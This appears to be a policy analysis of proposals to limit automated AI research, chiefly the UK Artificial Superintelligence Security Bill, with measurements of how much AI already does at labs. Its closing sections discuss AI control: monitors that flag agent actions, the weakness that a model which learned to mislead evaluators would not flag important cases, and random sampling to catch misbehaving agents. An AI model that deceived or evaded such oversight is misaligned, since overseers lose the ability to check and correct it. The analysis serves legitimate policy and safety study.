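The length of the wait matters a lot in a fast loop. Suppose that each generation is 10 percent better than the last and that training takes no time. With a 14-day wait, a company could complete 26 generations in a year, and the last would be about 12 times better than the starting system. A 60-day wait would allow 6 generations and a system 1.77 times better, and a 90-day wait would allow 4 generations and a system 1.46 times better. A long enough wait could therefore prevent an intelligence explosion even if AI systems did all the research.

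Training currently takes months, so a short wait matters much less. If a training run lasts 90 days and the company starts the next one only after the wait, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by about 16 percent, and a wait of 60 to 90 days lengthens it by about 67 to 100 percent. The actual delay would probably be smaller, because the company's engineers and older models could continue preparing the next run during the wait.

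A waiting period also gives people time to take part but, unlike the Beijing line, doesn't require them to. They could let it pass and then hand the whole job to the machine. Under Amodei's scheme, preventing that would depend on the other principles. The authorities could block a model that the tests show to be unsafe, and under the fifth principle they could stop the training or use of highly capable models that fail to meet safety standards. These powers amount to a conditional prohibition and are closer to ControlAI's licensing system than the word "pacing" suggests.

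Anthropic also postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Amodei said the delay was for work on security and alignment, not because of any incident, and that Anthropic would extend it if the work was unfinished. According to NTV, the company had moved dozens of technical staff from improving capabilities to safety and oversight, and planned to move more than 100 others.

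Anthropic fears the loop, but it has also presented it to investors as a commercial advantage. Earlier in November, before the company first sold shares to the public, its co-founder Tom Brown described "compute multipliers" in a video for investors. A fourfold multiplier lets a company train the same model with 25 units of computing power instead of 100. According to the transcript that Willison published, Brown said that as Anthropic approached recursive self-improvement, Claude would be able to find such multipliers by itself, so they would accumulate ever faster. This does not strictly contradict Amodei's position that Congress should slow the process, since people could still set the goals and approve each model.

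Anthropic's competitors kept releasing models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on Amodei's essay, counts four advanced Gemini 4 models that Google had released since mid-October. Anthropic itself had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол*.

Critics attacked the plan from both sides. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, told the industry that regulating the largest laboratories would let them write the rules and shut out newcomers, and that nobody would supervise the officials with the power to stop a model. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, thought the plan was too weak. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), he and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently.

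Amodei opposes a full pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. thezvi asked him whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. If he would, he disagrees with supporters of a ban mainly about whether China can be brought in. If he would not, they disagree about whether anyone knows how to build such systems safely, and thezvi found no argument in the essay that anyone does.

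The American elections in November made some kind of AI legislation more likely. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and their leaders have called for an AI bill, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Trump, who has dismissed calls for regulation, could still veto it.

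## The UK Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill of 2026

In September 2026, the same month Amodei proposed pacing the frontier, the Labour MP Alex Sobel asked the UK Parliament to make some automated AI research a crime. ControlAI wrote his bill, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. ControlAI's 2024 plan had left the edge cases of "no AIs improving AIs" to the courts. A criminal law needs clearer limits, because people have to know which research could send them to prison.

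### From campaign to bill

ControlAI's pilot campaign had won over about 20 parliamentarians. By December 2025, more than 100 British lawmakers supported the campaign, according to California Insider's *More Than 100 UK Lawmakers Back Call for Regulations on Advanced AI*. They included Viscount Camrose, a former AI minister, and Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former defence secretary. In a House of Lords debate on 29 January 2026, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked about plans for an international moratorium on superintelligence and thanked ControlAI for its support (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 29th January 2026*).

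Sobel announced the bill in the PoliticsHome article *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, where he cited over 125 supporters. They had endorsed binding rules on the most powerful AI. Such rules could take many forms, so the figure does not show how many of them support this bill.

Their complaint was partly about delay. Labour's manifesto had promised binding regulation of the few companies that develop the most powerful models. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) pointed out that the government had introduced no such bill more than a year after the election. When a peer asked what powers ministers were considering, Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied for the government that people should take the possibility of superintelligence seriously, but that existing rules already regulated AI (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial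 Intelligence*, 2025).

Sobel first tried to amend a cyber security bill to give ministers a "kill switch" for dangerous AI systems. He thought this power was necessary but would not settle what to do about AI that is more capable than the people guarding it. The new bill aims to stop anyone from building such a system. The parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg supported the drafting, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence).

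Sobel introduced the bill as a private member's bill, one brought by an MP or peer who is not a minister. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, a law firm's commentary, explains that such bills very rarely become law because parliamentary time is short and they usually lack government support. Members often use them to draw attention to a problem. *Private Members’ Bill on Artificial Intelligence Introduced in House of Lords* (Brown, 2023) describes an earlier example, Lord Holmes's bill to regulate AI. Holmes reintroduced it in March 2025, and UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025) lists only its formal first reading.

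On 8 September Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbench MP make a short speech in favour of a new law. He told the Commons that a superintelligence in Britain would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres".

### Superintelligence as a threat to the state

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* has 42 sections in six parts. The version Parliament prints could differ in detail, but the definition of superintelligence that Pinsent Masons quoted after the bill's introduction is almost identical to ControlAI's.

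Under that definition, an AI system is a superintelligence if it can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police. The definition does not mention human intelligence, so a system that could disable police communications across the country might qualify even if it was worse than a child at most other tasks, while a system that was brilliant at mathematics but had no way to interfere with the authorities would not.

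This suits a security law, but nobody can safely test whether a system could defeat the army. The bill therefore also controls three kinds of "precursor", which officials can observe earlier.

| Category | What it covers | Treatment | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Systems able to overcome the state's authorities | Ban on developing, deploying or operating them | Life imprisonment; large fines for companies |
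| Precursor accelerants | Automated AI research, plus anything ministers add | Ban, with no licence available | The same |
| Precursor skills | Cyberattack, harmful manipulation of people, acquiring money, developing weapons and other high-risk technology | Compulsory precautions against improving them | A fine that ministers set, or life if the improvement is deliberate |
| Precursor resources | AI computing power, plus anything ministers add | Monitoring of large suppliers | A civil penalty, or two years in prison for concealing information |

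The rules on skills are the most complicated. Developers would have to filter dangerous material out of their training data and avoid rewarding a model for dangerous behaviour. They would also have to watch for skills that carry over to others, as programming might to hacking. Ministers would have to explain to Parliament why these precautions were adequate and not excessive, then review that explanation at least every six months. A developer who set out to make a model materially better at one of the four skills would commit the same offence as someone deliberately building a superintelligence.

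### Automated AI research as an "accelerant"

An accelerant is a scientific or technological objective that would make superintelligence significantly more likely or feasible if somebody achieved it. The Secretary of State would have to specify automated AI research as one. The definition of such research covers AI systems that act "with material autonomy" and do AI research to a substantial extent. Six kinds of work are listed as examples:

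- choosing research questions, training methods or experiments
- building, training or testing AI systems
- producing data to improve them
- designing the feedback and rewards that shape them
- managing research projects from beginning to end
- designing or making AI chips and other specialised hardware

An AI system acts with material autonomy if it determines or materially influences the aims, designs or methods of the research, and no person has specified or approved these "in advance of each material stage".

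The first condition is easy to meet, since a model that suggests a better experiment influences the research, so whether the ban applies depends almost entirely on the second, material autonomy. Suppose an engineer approves an idea for a new training method on Friday, along with a list of experiments, and AI agents run them over the weekend. If the engineer planned every experiment, the agents have no material autonomy. If the agents abandon the idea on Saturday, devise another and start testing it, they have probably begun a new stage without approval. A company that deliberately set up its research to work this way would be committing a crime under the bill.

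Approval must come before the work, so an engineer could not make work done over a weekend legal by reviewing it on Monday. But the bill does not define "material stage", so a company might argue that a six-month programme had only two or three stages and that its director approved each one. Anyone can give the approval, whether or not they are qualified to judge the research.

The bill requires only human approval, whereas the Beijing red line also requires human assistance. Under the bill, AI could propose and carry out every step as long as a person approved each stage beforehand. Waiting for that approval would still slow the loop down.

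The definition leaves another gap because it describes an accelerant as an objective, "enabling" AI to do research autonomously. This clearly covers a company that tries to automate its laboratory, even if it fails. The definition less clearly covers a company that buys a finished research agent from abroad and uses it, since somebody else has already achieved the objective. A court might well include such use, but the drafters could remove the doubt by banning the activity directly.

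### Where the test of meaningful human control applies

The bill also contains a stronger test of human involvement, but it applies only to the four precursor skills. An AI system has one of these skills "independently" if there is no "meaningful human direction or control" over the main steps. Human involvement does not count if it is "nominal or perfunctory", or if it consists of giving the system resources or carrying out its instructions.

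The test for automated research has no such wording. If a person clicked "approve" on an AI's plan for a cyberattack without reading it, the system would count as acting independently, but if they approved its plan for a new AI model the same way, the research might count as approved and be legal. Judges could decide that approval requires more than a click, but courts are often reluctant to widen an offence that carries a life sentence. ControlAI could fix the problem by using the stronger test in both places.

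### Offences and penalties

The bill would make automated AI research an offence in two ways. Section 14 forbids intentionally engaging in it. Section 7, the general ban on developing superintelligence, counts it as an activity designed to facilitate that development. In the terms used for the earlier proposals, the bill would ban an activity, so a company could own a model able to do AI research alone, provided it did not set out to have the model do so.

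"Person" includes companies and partnerships, and the ban also binds the Crown, so government laboratories would have to obey it. An individual who was partly responsible for a company's offence, or who took part in the work, would also be guilty. To escape conviction, an employee would have to show that they did not intend to contribute, could not reasonably have known they were contributing, and took all reasonable steps to avoid contributing.

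The maximum sentence for an individual would be life imprisonment. A judge would have to consider the offender's seniority and any steps they had taken to reduce the risk. A company could face a fine of £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever was greater. For each day the offence continued, the court could add up to 5 percent of the company's average daily turnover. A company with a turnover of £10 billion would risk a fine of £1 billion, plus about £1.4 million a day. The court would also have to confiscate the models, code, data and hardware involved and order their destruction, except for anything needed as evidence.

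The bill makes no exception for safety research, unlike Amodei's waiting period. Neither good intentions nor compliance with a company's own safety policy is a defence to a charge of deliberately developing superintelligence. A laboratory that let agents design experiments on how to supervise stronger AI would still need approval for each stage.

The offences depend on intention or recklessness. If a model began improving itself unprompted, its developer would not have broken section 14. Prosecutors would instead have to show that the developer had recklessly disregarded a substantial risk of creating a superintelligence. The bill would presume the risk was substantial if the developer's work had made a model materially better at one of the four precursor skills, but prosecutors would still have to show that the developer had handled the risk unreasonably.

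The ban on automated research would also have no effect until the Secretary of State specified it in regulations. Other regulations under the bill are due within six months, but these have no deadline, so a reluctant minister could delay them.

### The Home Secretary's powers

ControlAI gives the enforcement powers to the Home Secretary, who is responsible for policing and domestic security. The Home Secretary could delegate them to a public authority, such as the AI Security Institute, but would remain responsible.

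Large suppliers of computing power would have to record who their customers were, how much they used and, where known, what they used it for. Suppliers of any size would have to report customers they suspected of breaking the law. Customers would not need a licence, however much computing power they bought.

Inspectors could enter business premises, examine records and demand access to an AI system. They could test it without letting the company watch, which would make it harder to train the system to pass. Records matter most for automated research, because they would show whether a person had approved each stage, but the bill does not require laboratories to keep such records.

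The Home Secretary could issue a suspension notice to stop a company's work if they reasonably believed that the company was breaking the rules, or was likely to, and that the work could contribute to a superintelligence. They could also issue an emergency direction to stop work without suspecting a breach, if a model's precursor skills were approaching a dangerous level. The direction would last up to six months, and the Home Secretary could renew it after giving Parliament reasons. Ignoring either order could lead to two years in prison. The draft contains no special right of appeal, so a company would probably have to ask a court to review the decision.

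The bill would also give whistleblowers anonymous reporting channels and immunity from prosecution. People who reported their own accidental breaches could avoid charges if they had taken the prescribed precautions.

### The duty to seek a treaty

These offences apply only to activities in the United Kingdom. An activity counts as taking place there if a substantial part of its technical, computational or organisational work does. A London team that directed a training run on chips in the United States could therefore commit an offence.

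The bill is meant to make up for this limit through diplomacy. The government would have to seek an international agreement that banned superintelligence, restricted its precursors and included inspections. Ministers would have to hold at least one international meeting on the subject every six months and report to Parliament every year. They would also have to make emergency plans with the armed forces and police in case somebody built a superintelligence in Britain or abroad.

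The bill would require ministers only to seek an international agreement, since no British law can make other countries sign one. They would have to consult only the governments of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. They could involve others, but the bill does not name China, and an agreement without China would leave out one of the two countries with the most advanced laboratories. Sobel conceded that the bill might not produce an international agreement on its own, but thought it would at least force the government to confront the threat.

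### What changed from ControlAI's 2025 brief

ControlAI's 2025 brief for British policymakers had prohibited "autonomous self-improvement", alongside its broader rule against AI systems improving other AI systems.

| | 2025 brief | 2026 bill | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research that people approve stage by stage | Forbidden, if the broader rule applies | Allowed | Looser |
| Minor help from AI | Forbidden, if the broader rule applies | Allowed | Looser |
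| Training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP | Licence required | No licence required | Looser |
| Autonomous design of AI chips | Not mentioned | Forbidden | Stricter |
| Punishment | None specified | Up to life imprisonment | Stricter |
| Enforcement | Independent regulator under the science department | Home Secretary | More political control |

The bill would let a model write most of the code for its successor, as long as people approved each stage in advance. *A Narrow Path* would have forbidden a model from writing that much of the code.

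The bill covers a wider range of work. "Autonomous self-improvement" could have meant only a model improving itself, while the bill covers autonomous work on any AI system, including a competitor's. It also drops the exemption that *A Narrow Path* gave to chip design.

Without licences, no regulator would examine a company's plans before a large training run. The company would decide for itself whether its research was legal, and an inspector might later find that it was not.

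### The government's response

The government refused to support the bill before Sobel introduced it. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers said a ban was not the "right approach", although they were exploring narrower measures against threats to national security. Three days after Sobel introduced the bill, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to change course. The signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, according to Stan (2026) in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. They also wanted Burnham to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a treaty.

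Ministers rejected the kill switch too. The Cabinet Office said that Britain could not "simply turn AI off" and that blocking access would not prevent other countries from developing or misusing a system, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). The same argument applies to a national ban. Sobel answers that the national ban is a first step towards an international one.

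By late November Burnham had accepted much of the campaigners' view of the problem. He told a committee of MPs on 30 November that recursive self-improvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". He based this on a letter from the AI Security Institute, which believed, with high uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. The Reuters report *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, published in The Straits Times, adds that the institute saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

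Burnham's remedy was a "Manchester Compact" that the G20 would sign in November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out its four guardrails: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and AI for the public good. None of them bans automated research, but Burnham did say he wanted human control "at every level" of AI development, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). A rule that people must approve each stage of AI research beforehand would be one way to put that into law.

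### Legal commentary and objections

Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, a legal commentary, called the bill arguably the most significant legislative step on AI safety in Britain so far, but doubted that it would get much further. The Jakarta Post's *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* (2026) considered the bill's security framing more important than its chances of passing, because governments accept economic costs more readily when security is at stake. The bill puts the Home Secretary in charge, which fits that analysis.

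Raus (2026), in *It Wouldn’t Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence*, criticized the British proposal and a similar American one. He argued that superintelligence has no agreed definition, that a ban would stop all improvement of AI models, that existing laws cover fraud and hacking, and that China would not comply.

The bill defines superintelligence, but a company could hardly know in advance whether its system met the definition. The claim about improvement is too strong as a criticism of the rules on research, since people could still improve models with AI's help. It is a stronger criticism of the rules on skills. A model that is better at programming may also be better at hacking, and the resulting presumption of risk could make a company hesitate to train any much stronger general model in Britain. Existing laws against hacking mostly punish harm after it happens, which is little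 use if the harm is irreversible. China's compliance would depend on the treaty that the government would have to seek. The bill has no fallback if the talks fail, so British laboratories would still be under the ban while their foreign competitors were not.

### The bill in December 2026

The bill's second reading, at which MPs would first debate it in full, was due on 13 November. Six days later Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, led a debate on controlling advanced AI. Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, described it as the first on the subject in the Commons chamber, so MPs had probably not debated Sobel's bill on 13 November. In early December the bill still had no government support. The parliamentary session began in May 2026 and is unlikely to end before late 2027. Sobel therefore has time to try again, but he would need the government to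 make parliamentary time for the bill.

### The American bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress on 23 September. Their definition of superintelligence includes AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and AI able to disempower humanity. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty" in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

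Their bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. According to Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, the pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and both versions of the bill were still in committee as of November.

Casar said the American bill would immediately halt dangerous capabilities, including "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans", according to the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. By that description, it would restrict what a model is able to do, whereas the British bill would allow the ability and punish its unapproved use.

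## What each text would forbid in an AI laboratory today

How much the British bill or any earlier text would change a laboratory's work depends on how much of its research AI already does. AI companies have published several measurements of this in 2026, nearly all of them about their own work.

### How much of the research AI does

| Measure | Latest figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code | Over 80 percent (May 2026) | Lines merged into production that Anthropic's records attribute to Claude |
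| Claude's share of Anthropic's code contributions | Over 90 percent (September 2026) | Not defined |
| AI research at Anthropic that Claude "leads" | 26 percent (August 2026), up from under 1 percent in February | Claude completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises |
| AI research at Anthropic where Claude leads or "collaborates" | Over 90 percent (August 2026) | Claude does at least large parts of the task, if need be under close direction |
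| OpenAI's "automated research intern" | Reached, according to OpenAI (September 2026) | Well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction |

The 80 and 90 percent figures for code measure different things, so they do not show a rise. In May Anthropic counted only lines that reached production, and its leaders already estimated 90 percent or more with scripts and experimental code included. The newer figure comes from the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale. According to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026), Anthropic does not explain in the prospectus whether a "contribution" is a line, an edit or a set of changes, or how much of Claude's code people rework before using it. Anthropic also warns investors that no third party has verified several of its operating figures.

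The volume of code has grown faster than Claude's share of it. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that the average engineer's daily output of code from July to September was more than 45 times the 2024 average. Code volume is a poor measure of progress, though. When the multiple was 8 in the spring, Anthropic said it almost certainly overstated the real gain in productivity.

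The "leads" figure is based on a scale by Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, where no person takes part. Claude collaborates at AL3 and leads at AL4, Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*. At AL5 an AI system would find a problem, work out a solution, build and test it, and put it into use by itself. Anthropic has not reached that level in any area it measured, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. The company acknowledges that its own models made the ratings, using Slack messages and other internal records.

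Claude also judged the Claude models' answers in Anthropic's test of research judgement. Anthropic found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Mythos Preview's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for the best model five months earlier. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions did better only about 20 percent of the time.

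Ghaffary mentions in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI published its own update on automating research in early September. OpenAI announced in the update that it had reached its "intern" goal, but Help Net Security reported that a person still had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. Work that needs this much help is probably closer to Anthropic's "collaborates" than to its "leads", though the two companies' measures were not designed to be compared.

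CSET found that evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures that would make the evidence more systematic, such as the share of research spending that goes to capital, including computing power, instead of people. It also proposes tracking whether human oversight keeps pace with the research. None of the figures in the table measures this.

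### An outside estimate

The best independent evidence comes from METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed employees between 12 August and 29 October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, also with much uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it.

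In informal Slack polls in October, staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company equally. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in its risk report, citing the small sample, the coarse questions and how Anthropic framed them.

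METR's own estimate is hard to check because Anthropic, which had the right to censor non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. That fear is reasonable, but the cuts leave outsiders trusting METR's judgement instead of the company's.

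The researchers told METR that they use the models mainly as assistants and that fully autonomous contributions are minor so far. That fits the "leads" figure fairly well, since a person still supervises at AL4.

### Five practices and five texts

The table shows how the texts differ on four current laboratory practices and one that has not yet begun. The verdicts assume that each text binds the laboratory. For the UK bill, they also assume that Parliament has passed it, that the minister has specified automated AI research as an accelerant and that the work takes place in Britain. The verdicts on *A Narrow Path* are based on the 2024 plan, not ControlAI's later briefs. Where a verdict depends on a single word, the table quotes that word.

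| Practice | Principle 22 | Beijing line | *A Narrow Path* | Global Call's example | UK bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model writes most of the code and people review it | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden for code that builds models ("major") | Allowed | Disputed ("advance") |
| A model leads a research task under supervision | Allowed | Disputed ("assistance") | Forbidden ("major") | Disputed ("significantly") | Forbidden unless a person approves each stage first |
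| A model produces training data or grades for another model | Allowed | Allowed | Disputed ("major") | Allowed | Disputed ("influences") |
| Agents improve a safety property of a model | Allowed | Disputed ("assistance") | Disputed ("improving") | Allowed | Forbidden unless a person approves each stage first |
| A model runs the whole training cycle for its successor after one human sign-off | Allowed under controls ("strict") | Forbidden ("assistance") | Forbidden | Allowed ("authorization") | Forbidden ("each") |

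Principle 22 would forbid none of these practices, because it requires only controls. It probably does not apply to the first four, since it covers systems "designed to" improve themselves and Claude is a general model. That defence is getting weaker. Anthropic's prospectus describes a cycle of "closing the loop", in which each version of Claude helps to build the next, and presents it as one of the company's main advantages over competitors. Having told investors this, Anthropic will find it harder to argue that it did not design its models to improve themselves.

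### Code that a model writes and people review

Under *A Narrow Path*, a share above 80 percent makes it difficult to deny that the AI has a "major" role. But the rule concerns the code that trains and tests models, and Anthropic's published figure covers its whole codebase, including its products, so a regulator would need a different figure. An engineer might also argue that the ideas are the major contribution and that Claude only writes the code. That would have been a good argument in 2024, but Anthropic now reports that its engineers supply the goal and no longer need to supply the method.

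That change matters even more under the UK bill, which requires a person to specify or approve the "methods" in advance of each material stage. If an engineer asks Claude for a faster data pipeline and reads the code once it is written, the engineer approves the method only after Claude has chosen it and carried it out. The company could reply that the next material stage begins when the code runs in a training experiment, so a review before merging is early enough. However, the bill refers to stages of "direction or design", and writing the code is arguably part of the design, so a court could rule either way.

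The Beijing line and the Global Call's example would allow this as long as the reviewer is human. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer also reads each proposed change before it can be merged. In a retrospective test, Anthropic found that this tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. The Beijing line requires human approval but does not require the approver to read the code, so an engineer could satisfy it by merging whatever the tool passes.

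### Research that a model leads

At AL3 a person directs the work closely, which is assistance in any ordinary sense of the word. At AL4 the person writes a high-level prompt and supervises, and it is doubtful that this amounts to the "assistance" the Beijing line requires. If the line falls between these two levels, up to 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research would cross it. The actual share would be smaller, because the line covers only work by which a system improves itself or creates one at least similar in ability. Much research, such as finding out why a training run crashed, does neither directly.

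The word "significantly" in the Global Call's example exempts small improvements, even though a supervisor who authorises a task has not necessarily authorised every improvement that results from it. If Anthropic's doubled pace comes from many small gains, it could have happened without any single change that the rule would forbid.

The UK bill is the strictest of the three texts that depend on human permission. Under it, a model that chooses its own methods from a high-level prompt acts with material autonomy unless a person approves those methods before each stage. A laboratory could comply by making the model submit a plan for approval each time. That would move much of its AL4 work back towards AL3, which may be what the drafters want.

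*A Narrow Path* leaves little to discuss, because a model that leads the research has a major role in it.

### Training data and grades

Anthropic's prospectus lists generating training data, processing it and automating evaluations among Claude's tasks. To decide whether such a role is "major" under *A Narrow Path*, a regulator might ask whether the training would have worked without the model's contribution. It probably would have if the model supplied 5 percent of the examples, but it would not have if the model supplied all the grades, and in that case the ban would apply.

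The Beijing line applies only if the model being trained would at least come close to its teacher in ability, so it does not cover a large model producing training data for a small one. When the two are equally capable, the engineers who set up the training provide the human approval and assistance that the line requires. The Global Call's example does not cover one model producing training data for another, because it concerns systems that improve "themselves".

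The UK bill names both data and "training signals", but only for systems acting with material autonomy. If a person writes the marking scheme and a model applies it to a million answers, the model has not determined the method. If the model also writes the marking scheme, it "materially influences" the method, and a person has to approve the scheme before it is used in training. The difficult cases lie between these two, such as when a model applies a person's one-line instruction to reward helpful answers and might have to decide what "helpful" means for each of a million answers.

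### Agents that make a model safer

None of the five texts exempts safety research. Under the UK bill, each new hypothesis that Anthropic's agents tried in their work on supervising stronger models could count as a new material stage, and nobody approved the hypotheses individually.

The second sentence of the Beijing line covers the practice. A safer version of a model with the same abilities is a new system of "similar" abilities, so agents that trained one without human help would cross the line even if it were no more capable. People did help in Anthropic's experiment, though the company wrote that "direction-setting was the only meaningful role a human played". The company could argue that this counts as assistance, while a critic could quote the same sentence to show how little people helped.

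The disputed word in *A Narrow Path* is "improving". Miotti's reasons for the ban concern rising abilities, which suggests that it does not cover safety work. But safety work is hard to separate from work that raises abilities, because a model that follows its instructions more reliably is both safer and more useful for building the next model.

Exempting safety research from a ban would spare a small part of what the agents do. In a sample week in July, about 12 percent of the computing power behind Anthropic's AI-driven research went to safety, compared with about 6 percent for all its AI research. The Beijing signatories had asked developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety. Shares of budget and of computing power are not directly comparable because, as Anthropic points out, some safety research takes much time and little computing power. According to the website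 Globaia, METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power, but Anthropic dropped that check before METR reached any conclusions.

### A whole training cycle after one signature

No company claims to do this yet. McCandlish's summary of METR's view is that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. But according to IFP, leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI research will be fully automated by 2028, and a simple forecast by METR has over 99 percent of the tasks automated by 2032. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read Anthropic's prospectus as making the closed loop the core of its business plan, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals without it. (Mowshowitz is the blogger thezvi.)

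Suppose a director signs a one-page authorisation, and a model then selects the data and designs, trains and tests its successor. Principle 22 now applies because the company has designed the system to produce improved successors, but the company would only have to show that its controls were "strict". The Beijing line forbids the cycle because no human assisted, and *A Narrow Path* forbids it outright.

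The Global Call's example allows it because the director explicitly authorised it, though the organisers' separate example on termination would still require an off switch.

Under the UK bill, the answer depends on the word "each". The cycle contains several stages of design, and one signature could cover them all only if the director had already approved the choices at every stage, which would leave few choices to the model. A director who signed without approving those choices could face life imprisonment.

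### How many minutes an approval gets

Three of the five texts (the Beijing line, the Global Call's example and the UK bill) allow an otherwise forbidden act if a human approves it. The value of that approval depends partly on how long the person has to decide.

In August about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. If they run day and night, they work 30,000 × 168 = 5.04 million hours a week. The number of approvals depends on how often each agent needs a person to decide, so the calculation uses three rates.

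It also needs a figure for the number of reviewers. Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September, including its lawyers and sales staff. If all of them reviewed for 40 hours each, they would have 12.72 million minutes a week, which is an upper bound. A more plausible assumption is that 2,000 engineers and researchers each spend 10 hours a week on reviews, or 1.2 million minutes in total.

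| Each agent needs a decision | Decisions per week | Time for each, all 5,300 employees | Time for each, 2,000 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every hour | 5,040,000 | 2.5 minutes | 14 seconds |
| Every 8 hours | 630,000 | 20 minutes | 1.9 minutes |
| Every 24 hours | 210,000 | 61 minutes | 5.7 minutes |

The hourly rate is modest. Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August, or about 45 per agent per hour if they all came from these 30,000 agents. Most would be trivial, such as opening a file, and the top row is calculated as if only one in 45 needed a person's attention. If people had to approve all billion decisions, the entire staff working full time would have had about three seconds for each.

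Suppose a reviewer needs 30 minutes to understand a change to training code. Keeping up with hourly decisions would then take 63,000 full-time reviewers, about 12 times Anthropic's whole staff. In this example, the company has 2,000 part-time reviewers, who could not keep up.

An engineer who approves each change after 14 seconds has given explicit human approval under the Beijing line and explicit authorisation under the Global Call's example. Approval given before the work began might also satisfy the UK bill, because the bill's test of "meaningful" human direction does not cover research. In all three cases, the records would show a name and a time beside every change.

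The company could also have each decision cover more work. If one team leader approved a week's plan for 100 agents, the whole company would need only 300 decisions a week, and each leader could spend a morning on one. But each approval would cover 16,800 hours of work not yet done, and the agents would decide how to interpret the plan. Whether the UK bill allows this depends on how many material stages a week contains.

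Or it could have machines decide what people see. Anthropic's safety monitoring already works this way. An automatic monitor checks every agent action before it happens and blocked about one in 47,000 in August. A second system flags some 100,000 transcripts a week for review, and about 50 of those reach a person, who can spend hours on each. The monitors look for misbehaviour and do not approve research, but a company short of reviewers could easily extend the same arrangement to approvals. People would then judge only the cases an AI system had picked out, and a system that had learned to mislead its evaluators would not pick out the important ones.

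Checking a random sample avoids that weakness. At 30 minutes each, the 2,000 reviewers could read 40,000 changes a week, or 0.8 percent of the hourly decisions. They would almost certainly miss a single harmful change, but if the agents made 100, the reviewers would have a 55 percent chance of reading at least one. Sampling is a fair way to learn whether agents are misbehaving, though it is not approval, because the other 99.2 percent of the changes go ahead without any human decision.

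The remaining choice is to make the agents wait. If the 2,000 reviewers make 40,000 careful decisions a week and each hour of an agent's work needs one, they could keep about 240 agents busy around the clock, rather than 30,000.

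## How a ban could be enforced and checked

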